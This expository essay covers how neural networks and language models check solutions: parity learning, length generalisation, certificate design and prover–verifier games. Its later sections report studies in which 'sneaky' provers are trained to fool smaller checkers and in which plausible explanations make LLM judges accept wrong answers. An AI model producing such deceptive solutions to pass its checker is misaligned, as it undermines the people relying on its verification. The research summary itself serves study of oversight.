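A few dozen examples are enough to identify the right set of positions. A wrong set gives the wrong verdict on half of all strings, so each random example rules it out with probability one half. After 37 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits all of them is below 1%. A program can also find the right set quickly by solving linear equations, since each example gives one equation about which positions count, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. About 50 examples almost always determine the answer.

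Gradient training has much more trouble learning the parity rule, because a nearly correct checker does no better than chance. A checker that uses nine of the ten correct positions and ignores the tenth is right exactly half the time. In the colouring example, the hypothetical checker that overlooks one edge out of six is right 97.5% of the time. Training can therefore improve a colouring checker one piece at a time, but it gets almost no signal from a partly correct parity checker.

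One can put a number on this. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity of a set of positions $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x)$ of its bits. With a squared-error loss, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is, for each weight, proportional to the average of $g(x)\chi_S(x)$ over random strings $x$. The function $g$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to that weight. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, and this implies

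$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}[g(x)\chi_S(x)]\big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2].$$

This total is split among all 847,660,528 candidates, so for a typical hidden set the useful signal is at most about 1/29,000 of the size of $g$. Random variation between examples hides a signal that small unless the learner averages over about 850 million strings.

Intermediate steps can remove the difficulty. If each training example also shows the running parity after every relevant bit, the learner can look for one position at a time among at most 40. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work proved that transformers can learn parity by gradient training when they write a chain of thought.

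If the prompt lists the ten positions, the model doesn't have to learn the rule. It only has to look up ten bits and count the ones, so its success depends on whether it carries out those steps reliably. Prompts for colouring, SAT and planning normally state the rule too, so hidden parities can't explain why GPT-4 rejected valid colourings. Hidden parities matter more for reward models and other checkers that have to infer a standard from labelled examples.

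A model still has to learn to turn a stated rule into a series of steps. Gemini did not do this reliably on Blocksworld unless the prompt spelled out the procedure.

### Familiar words and formats

Training also affects which versions of a problem a model can handle. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that models trained to predict text do better when the task and the answer are common in text, even if the task is mechanical. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. The group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first model trained for long reasoning, and found that it also did better on likely text.

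These tests measure solving. In checking, GPT-4's rejection of valid Mystery Blocksworld plans fits the same pattern, but this evidence comes from one old model. Razin and colleagues provide broader evidence. They trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on answers that had been reworded or translated. The table shows the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing scores 50%.

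| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Similar chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat answers | The same answers, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat answers | The same answers in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat answers | The same answers in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |

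The most striking results are in the last two rows. The two kinds of reward model were equally good on the benchmark they had trained on. On mathematics in a different style, the explicit models did slightly better than they had on that benchmark, while the implicit ones were barely better than chance. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to how each kind of model computes its score. Training an implicit model raises the probability of the particular tokens in good answers, which may not raise the score of an equally good answer worded differently. An explicit model's score depends on the network's internal representation, which can be similar for the two answers.

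They also trained a third kind of checker, which reads the answer and replies "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it is correct. This is closest to how people ask a chatbot to check something. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 97.9% to 91.8% with the change of benchmark. So wording affects trained checkers, but how much depends heavily on how the network expresses its verdict. (The chat data record which answer people or models preferred, so only the mathematics rows concern correctness.)

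In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) described a graph colouring problem in different ways. The graphs had four to eight vertices, and each model had to give a colouring or say that none existed. One version used the terms vertices and colours. Another described cities joined by highways, where neighbouring cities must not build monuments to the same person. In a third, people refused to wear the same colour of shirt as their friends.

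The story considerably affected how well all four standard models did, but the easiest story varied between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than average with the shirts. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than average with them on graphs that had a colouring, and better on graphs that had none. A simple ranking from familiar to unfamiliar wording doesn't fit these results. The two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally made more mistakes with the shirts than with the mathematical version, and Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that their training may have contained many explicitly mathematical problems.

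Small changes in phrasing also mattered. In a fourth version of the prompt, models had to give a colouring or state that none existed, instead of answering whether one was possible. When this changed the results, models mostly did worse on graphs that had no colouring, which suggests that the new wording made them less likely to answer that none existed. A checking prompt could bias verdicts in the same way without changing the model's ability to compare colours.

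The benchmark measures solving, although a solver also has to compare the colours of neighbouring vertices. An unfamiliar story could make those comparisons less reliable or disrupt the search for a colouring, and the error rates don't distinguish between these two effects.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on whether formulas were satisfiable, then translated the same formulas into two other problems. One was vertex cover, which asks whether a given number of vertices can touch every edge of a graph. The other was packing objects into a three-dimensional grid. Most models gave the same answer to the original and translated versions on more than 80% of instances.

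Zhang and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that models follow stable decision rules across formats. Agreement alone is weak evidence for that, because many of the models tended to call every formula satisfiable. If a model answers "yes" to a random 90% of problems in each format, its answers will match 82% of the time. When a model's answers to a formula and its vertex cover version differed, the answer to the formula was more likely to be right. With the packing version, neither answer was more likely to be right.

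Their other measure deals with this bias by pairing each satisfiable formula with an almost identical unsatisfiable one and counting a success only if the model gets both right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. On this measure, models designed for reasoning did clearly better than the others, but even GPT-5 got worse as the formulas grew.

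This study also measures solving, but its paired design would suit a test of checking. An experimenter could pair each valid colouring with a copy in which one vertex has the wrong colour, as in the first section's example, and present both in several wordings. The results would show whether an unfamiliar format makes a model worse at telling the two apart or just more likely to reject both.

### Longer inputs than in training

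The PAC guarantee does not cover graphs larger than those in the training data. A network that has learned to check colourings of 10-vertex graphs might have learned the general rule, or something that works only up to that size. Researchers call success on longer inputs length generalisation.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that transformers tend to generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers do, such as selecting earlier positions that match a query. It leaves out operations that are hard for transformers to learn, including most arithmetic on positions.

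The conjecture fitted their experiments with small transformers. Networks trained on short inputs learned to count, sort, and copy sequences without repeated tokens, and could do the same with longer inputs. They failed on parity and ordinary addition, which have no short program of this kind. When the researchers changed the format so that a short program existed, for instance by adding intermediate steps to the parity task, the networks generalised much better.

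Checking a colouring looks like a favourable case, because the three-layer checker's look-ups and comparisons would make a short program that is the same for every graph size, provided the colours come before the edges. But larger graphs need more vertex names, and if "vertex 57" never appeared in training, the network has had no chance to learn to look it up. No published experiment seems to test the conjecture on colourings.

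*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) proves a version of the conjecture. It shows that, on tasks that a related language called C-RASP can express, a learner trained on long enough inputs will handle still longer ones. The proof assumes an idealised learner that always finds the simplest transformer that fits its data, by a particular measure of simplicity, so the guarantee does not extend to ordinary gradient training.

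Huang and colleagues analyse gradient training for a single-layer transformer with no information about word order. The model's task is to track a state through a list of actions, writing down the state after each action in a chain of thought. Gemini checked Blocksworld plans the same way when prompted to.

They prove that training on short lists is enough to learn the task, and that how far the skill extends to longer lists depends on the actions. With a clock hand, exactly one move leads from any given position to any other. For tasks with this property, the trained network can handle much longer lists than it saw in training. With a ball under one of five cups, where each action is one of the 120 ways to rearrange the cups, 24 different rearrangements take the ball from the first place to the third. For tasks like this, the proven gain is limited to a constant multiple of the training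 length.

The difference comes from attention. At each step, the network has to find the current state and the next action among everything it has read. In the cup task, other actions in the list partly match the right one, and as the list grows they draw more attention away from it. Results from experiments with small transformers matched the theory. Networks trained on a clock with six positions remained almost perfect on much longer lists, while those trained on the cup task soon began to fail.

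Circuit depth doesn't predict this result. The die with 60 orientations, from the section on computation, is as serial a task as the cups, but it shares the clock's property that exactly one action leads from any state to any other. Two tasks in the same complexity class can therefore differ in how well a trained network extends them.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the network can learn the cup task at greater lengths if it trains on its own chains. At each stage, it trains on chains it has written for lists of a certain length, after which it can solve lists twice as long. It then writes the chains for the next stage at the doubled length, which works because it is still reliable there and so doesn't train on its own mistakes.

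## Ease as the form of the certificate: short is not the same as easy to check

Whoever supplies a certificate can choose how much to write down. A bare solution is short but may leave the checker with a long calculation. Including the intermediate results makes the certificate longer but can make each part of the check trivial. The definition of NP allows both forms, since it limits the certificate's length only to a polynomial in the input size.

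### Twenty bits or a thousand and twenty

Suppose we want to know whether a circuit with 20 input bits and 1,000 AND, OR and NOT gates can output 1. The obvious certificate is a 20-bit input that makes it do so. The checker has to evaluate the gates in order, because each gate's output depends on the outputs of the gates that feed it. In the worst case, all 1,000 gates form a single chain.

Now suppose the certificate also lists the value of every gate. If an AND gate's listed inputs are 1 and 0, the checker only has to confirm that its listed output is 0. It can check the gates in any order, or all at once, and then confirm that the last gate's value is 1. The certificate is 51 times as long and the checker does as many gate operations as before, but no operation depends on the result of another.

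The extra values can't make a false claim pass. If the input makes the circuit output 0, a list that ends in 1 must contain at least one wrong gate value. The first gate in the circuit's order with a wrong value has correct inputs, so its listed output doesn't match them and its check fails.

Shortening the certificate makes checking harder. If the certificate gives only half of the input bits, the checker has to try all 1,024 ways of filling in the rest, and with no certificate it has to solve the problem itself.

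| Certificate | Length in bits | Gate operations, at most | Longest chain of dependent gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.05 billion | 1,000 |
| Half of the input | 10 | 1.02 million | 1,000 |
| The whole input | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The input and all gate values | 1,020 | 1,000 | 1 |

The long certificate is also a satisfying assignment for a SAT formula. An AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $g$ becomes three clauses: (not $g$ or $a$), (not $g$ or $b$), and ($g$ or not $a$ or not $b$). The whole circuit becomes about 3,000 clauses, plus one that requires the final output to be 1. This is why a shallow network can check a SAT assignment but probably can't check a bare circuit input.

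The two forms also differ in what happens after a mistake. A checker that evaluates the gates in order and gets gate 300 wrong may carry the error through to its verdict undetected. With the full list, the same mistake causes a false alarm at one gate, and the checker can recheck that gate's three bits. It still has to make 1,000 checks, though, and false alarms become more likely as the circuit grows.

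### Records of a whole computation

The same idea works for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin used it independently in the early 1970s to show that problems such as SAT are NP-complete. They treated the run of a Turing machine as a table in which each row shows the entire tape at one moment, with the machine's state marked at the cell it is reading.

In one step, the machine changes one cell and moves by at most one place. A cell's contents in the next row therefore depend only on that cell and its two neighbours in the current row. A checker can go through the table in overlapping windows two rows high and three cells wide. The machine accepts the input if every window follows the machine's rules, the first row contains the right input, and the last row shows an accepting state.

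A run of 1,000 steps gives a table of about a million cells, although more careful encodings are much shorter. The windows don't depend on one another, so a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel. Every problem in NP therefore has certificates that such a circuit can check. The limit on what one forward pass can compute (TC0) rules out some forms of certificate, but not any NP problem.

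The list of the twelve-faced die's orientations after every rotation is a record of intermediate states, and so are the block positions that Gemini wrote down when it checked bare plans. A chain of thought can therefore make up for a terse certificate, but the checker then has to work through the steps in order and could make a mistake at each one.

A solver's chain of thought doesn't record the billions of arithmetic operations the network performs to produce each token. A reader can therefore check whether the written steps support the answer, but not whether the network reached the answer that way.

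### Reading a few symbols of a longer proof

A checker has to read all of an ordinary record, because a false one may have only one flaw. If one of the 1,000 gate values is inconsistent with its inputs, a checker that inspects 20 random gates finds the fault only 2% of the time. To find it 99% of the time, it would have to inspect 990 gates.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of 1992 shows that a certificate for any NP problem can be written so that spot checks are enough. The new certificate is longer, but only polynomially. The checker uses a few random bits to choose which symbols to read, and it reads only a constant number of them, however large the instance is. If the instance has a solution and the certificate follows the required form, the checker always accepts. If there is no solution, it rejects every string with probability at least one half. Ten independent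 rounds reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance to less than one in a thousand.

This works because the encoding spreads every flaw over the whole text. For example, a 20-bit string can be encoded as a table with one entry for each of the $2^{20}$ sets of positions. Each entry gives the parity of the string's bits at those positions, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. Changing one bit of the string changes exactly half of the table, because half of all sets include that position. A single random entry therefore distinguishes the old table from the new one with probability one half.

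The checker also needs evidence that the table comes from some string. It can pick two random sets $S$ and $T$ and look up their entries, along with the entry for the set of positions that belong to exactly one of them. This third entry should be the sum of the other two, where 1 + 1 = 0. A table that is far from every genuine one often fails this test. The table has over a million entries for a 20-bit string, and the hard part of the theorem is to get a similar effect without exponential length.

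The person or program that writes such a certificate must start with an ordinary one and encode it exactly. The result is long and means nothing to a human reader. The checker still has to process the problem instance to know where to look in the certificate.

No one expects a language model's ordinary answer to have this form. In a colouring or a page of mathematics, a single line can be wrong while the rest are correct, so checking a few random lines gives no such guarantee. A model would also be poorly suited to writing the encoding token by token, and a program that could write it could run the ordinary check instead. Reading only a few symbols would save a transformer little computation, since it processes every token in its prompt.

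### Proofs that no solution exists

A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable can be hard to check because it is long, even though each step is trivial. Resolution, a standard proof method, has a single rule: from ($P$ or $x$) and ($Q$ or not $x$), conclude ($P$ or $Q$), where $P$ and $Q$ stand for whatever else each clause contains. A proof applies this rule until it reaches an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Checking a step only requires comparing three clauses.

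By the pigeonhole principle, $n+1$ pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only $n$ holes. The three-hole case is equivalent to showing that four vertices, all joined to one another, have no 3-colouring. As a SAT formula, this case has 12 variables and 22 clauses. With ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. Yet a person can see why the principle is true by counting. Cook had already shown in 1976 that polynomial-length proofs exist if the prover can also introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. So the length of a certificate depends on both the claim and the proof language. If some proof language had a short, efficiently checkable proof for every unsatisfiable formula, NP and co-NP would be equal.

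A model that claims a graph has no 3-colouring could give a clever one-paragraph argument instead of a very long record of its search, but the reader would then have to follow less mechanical reasoning.

### A cheap final check can leave hard intermediate ones

In the original five-vertex graph, A and D must have the same colour, although no edge joins them. If a solver starts by colouring A red and D green, the partial colouring breaks no rule but can't lead to a solution.

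In this graph, the dead end is easy to see. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that recognising such dead ends can be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem, even when finished answers are easy to check. From any circuit $\psi$, we can build a larger one with an extra input $s$, which outputs 1 if $s = 1$ or $\psi$ outputs 1. A complete input is easy to check by evaluating the gates, and one that works is easy to find by setting $s = 1$.

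Suppose a solver starts by setting $s = 0$. This step is good only if some input makes $\psi$ output 1. Since $\psi$ could be any circuit, judging the step requires solving circuit satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

Even a weak critic would be too much to hope for. Suppose a fast randomised critic never rejects a good step and rejects each bad one with probability one in a thousand. About 1,100 independent runs would catch a bad step two times out of three. If the critic worked for circuits of every size, it would give a fast randomised method for recognising unsatisfiable circuits, which most complexity theorists think does not exist.

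A good partial solution has a short certificate, namely a way to complete it. But a solver that can supply this has already solved the problem. A bad partial solution may have no short certificate.

In step-by-step grading, writing out the intermediate results makes it easier to check whether a step follows from the earlier ones, but not to judge whether it leads towards a solution. A grader that scores unfinished work for progress has to estimate whether it does.

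### Training the writer and the checker together

Theorists designed the forms of the certificates above by hand. In a prover–verifier game, two networks learn a form together. The prover sends a message, much like a certificate, and the verifier checks it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

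They show that the order of play matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, since the checker could use any information in them to say "no" when that is right. If the checker sees the problem instance before choosing its strategy, it can adopt the right answer to that instance and ignore the message. The game works as intended if the checker commits first and sees the instance only afterwards. The equilibria are then exactly the complete and sound protocols.

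In one experiment, the networks had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in a 10 by 10 image. The checker could see only part of the image, and the prover learned to send it the coordinates of the plus. Anil and colleagues then froze the checker and trained the prover further to deceive it, or optimised the messages directly. The checker still accepted every yes-instance and wrongly accepted at most 1% of the no-instances. A checker that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them. (The paper's tables label these results as precision, but they only make sense as specificity, the share of no-instances rejected, which is the term in the captions.)

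Anil and colleagues also write that it is easy to find a network that can't solve problems such as SAT but can check the proofs, though they did not test this. The constructions for shallow transformers support the claim that weights for such a network exist, and Razin and colleagues' network that recognised Hamiltonian cycles is some evidence that training can find them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to school mathematics. Their prover and checker came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments the checker had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training had these steps:

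1. Train the checker to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the checker rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the checker rates highly.
3. Add the new solutions to the checker's training data, reset both models to their starting weights, and begin the next round.

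OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) compares the game with training the prover only to get the right answer. Training only for correctness gave the highest accuracy, but the solutions became hard to follow and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from the starting model. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, but the prover gained only about half as much accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

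The published examples show how the wrong solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is right, but it doesn't match the problem. A checker that only looked for faulty steps would accept it, just as a checker of Turing machine records would accept a valid run on the wrong input if it skipped the first row.

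Training became unstable when the checker had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the checker was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small checker can't do the task and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a checker like itself, but they had not tuned the training for each size.

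Soundness here is a weaker goal than in the definition of NP. It covers only wrong solutions from provers of the same family, and the experiments could try only a few ways of finding them. After the initial round, attacks revealed no weakness within 8,000 training steps in a checker with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but they could still exploit the smaller standard checker until the fourth round.

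### Later versions of the game

A system can also use a fixed checking program and train only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), a small GPT model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer correct to a simple program. One possible certificate writes the answer as a sum or difference of multiples of the two numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. It divides both numbers, and because $53 = 212 - 159$, any number that divides both must also divide 53.

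With ordinary training, the model gave the right answer for almost all inputs but could not prove it. After training on successful exchanges with the program, it proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Training on annotated exchanges raised this to 96.7%. Finding the right answer and writing a certificate for it were therefore separate skills, even on a problem with a fast algorithm.

*Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Hammond and Adam-Day, generalises the framework to several provers and new ways for them to interact with the checker. Its experiments use a small graph problem and a task in which language models validate code. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead considers a person who questions a fixed model about its answer and may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. This is closer to everyday use, where nobody retrains the model to suit its reader.

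Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics for models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

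| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly differ from the solver's. The figures don't show that its solutions were easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the checker in the second round than in the first, but they ran no tests with people. They also note that their version of the ordinary game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

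### Worked steps and false acceptance

These methods train a writer to suit a checker. A simpler approach is to show the checker the solver's reasoning along with its answer. Several recent studies suggest that this can make checkers more likely to accept answers without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compares judgments of answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. On a set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% without seeing any reasoning, so it must have accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. It accepted even more answers when it could read the reasoning. On school mathematics, nearly all the weaker judges also accepted many more answers after reading the reasoning, in some cases almost all of them.

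A higher acceptance rate could be an improvement if the extra answers accepted were mostly correct. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) measures the effect on correct and wrong answers separately for 14 models that judge answers about images and text. Adding a plausible explanation reduced rejections of correct answers by about 11 percentage points on average, but rejections of wrong answers fell by a similar amount. The judges became more lenient, with no clear average change in their ability to distinguish right from wrong answers.

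The judges responded to the content of an explanation rather than just its presence. Explanations with no specific content made them slightly stricter, and explanations that didn't match the item raised false rejections by 30.7 points. But the judges didn't test the content well enough to benefit from it. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, whose strictness hardly changed when they were given plausible explanations. The problem may be smaller for stronger models, though this is based on only two models.

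More capable models don't seem to automatically write reasoning that is easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether a justification helps another language model recognise both correct and incorrect answers. On mathematics and factual questions, neither larger models nor further training produced more helpful justifications, and rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help either. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker models the opening parts of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models and finds that leading open models do relatively poorly at writing reasoning that other models can use. That study measures whether the weaker models then solve the problem, not whether they can check a finished solution.

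A fluent explanation may leave out what each claim depends on, whereas a list of gate values gives the checker something definite to test at every gate. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) comes closer to the circuit example, because its critic is given only the earlier steps that the step being checked depends on. In one example, step 4 uses steps 2 and 3 but not step 1, so the critic isn't given step 1. According to the paper, this greatly simplifies the critic's input without making its verdicts less accurate.

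The instructions for a step-by-step check can undo this advantage. Under a baseline prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the model must mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, even if the step itself follows correctly. The verdict on step 9 may then depend on the verdicts on all eight steps before it. To keep the checks independent, the model could judge only whether each step follows from the ones it cites, and a program could then trace which later steps rest on a faulty one.

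None of these studies uses certificates for NP problems. Gemini's success on Blocksworld is the best evidence that a detailed layout helps, but the checker wrote that layout itself. No published experiment seems to give a model the same graph colouring both as a bare list of colours and as a table of edges.

Such an experiment would need false tables as well as true ones. If B and D are both green, the colouring is invalid, but a solver could still write "BD: green, red: fine". A checker that trusted this row would accept the colouring, while one that looked up D's colour would reject it. If true tables lowered the false rejection rate but false ones raised the false acceptance rate, the model would be relying on the table instead of checking it.
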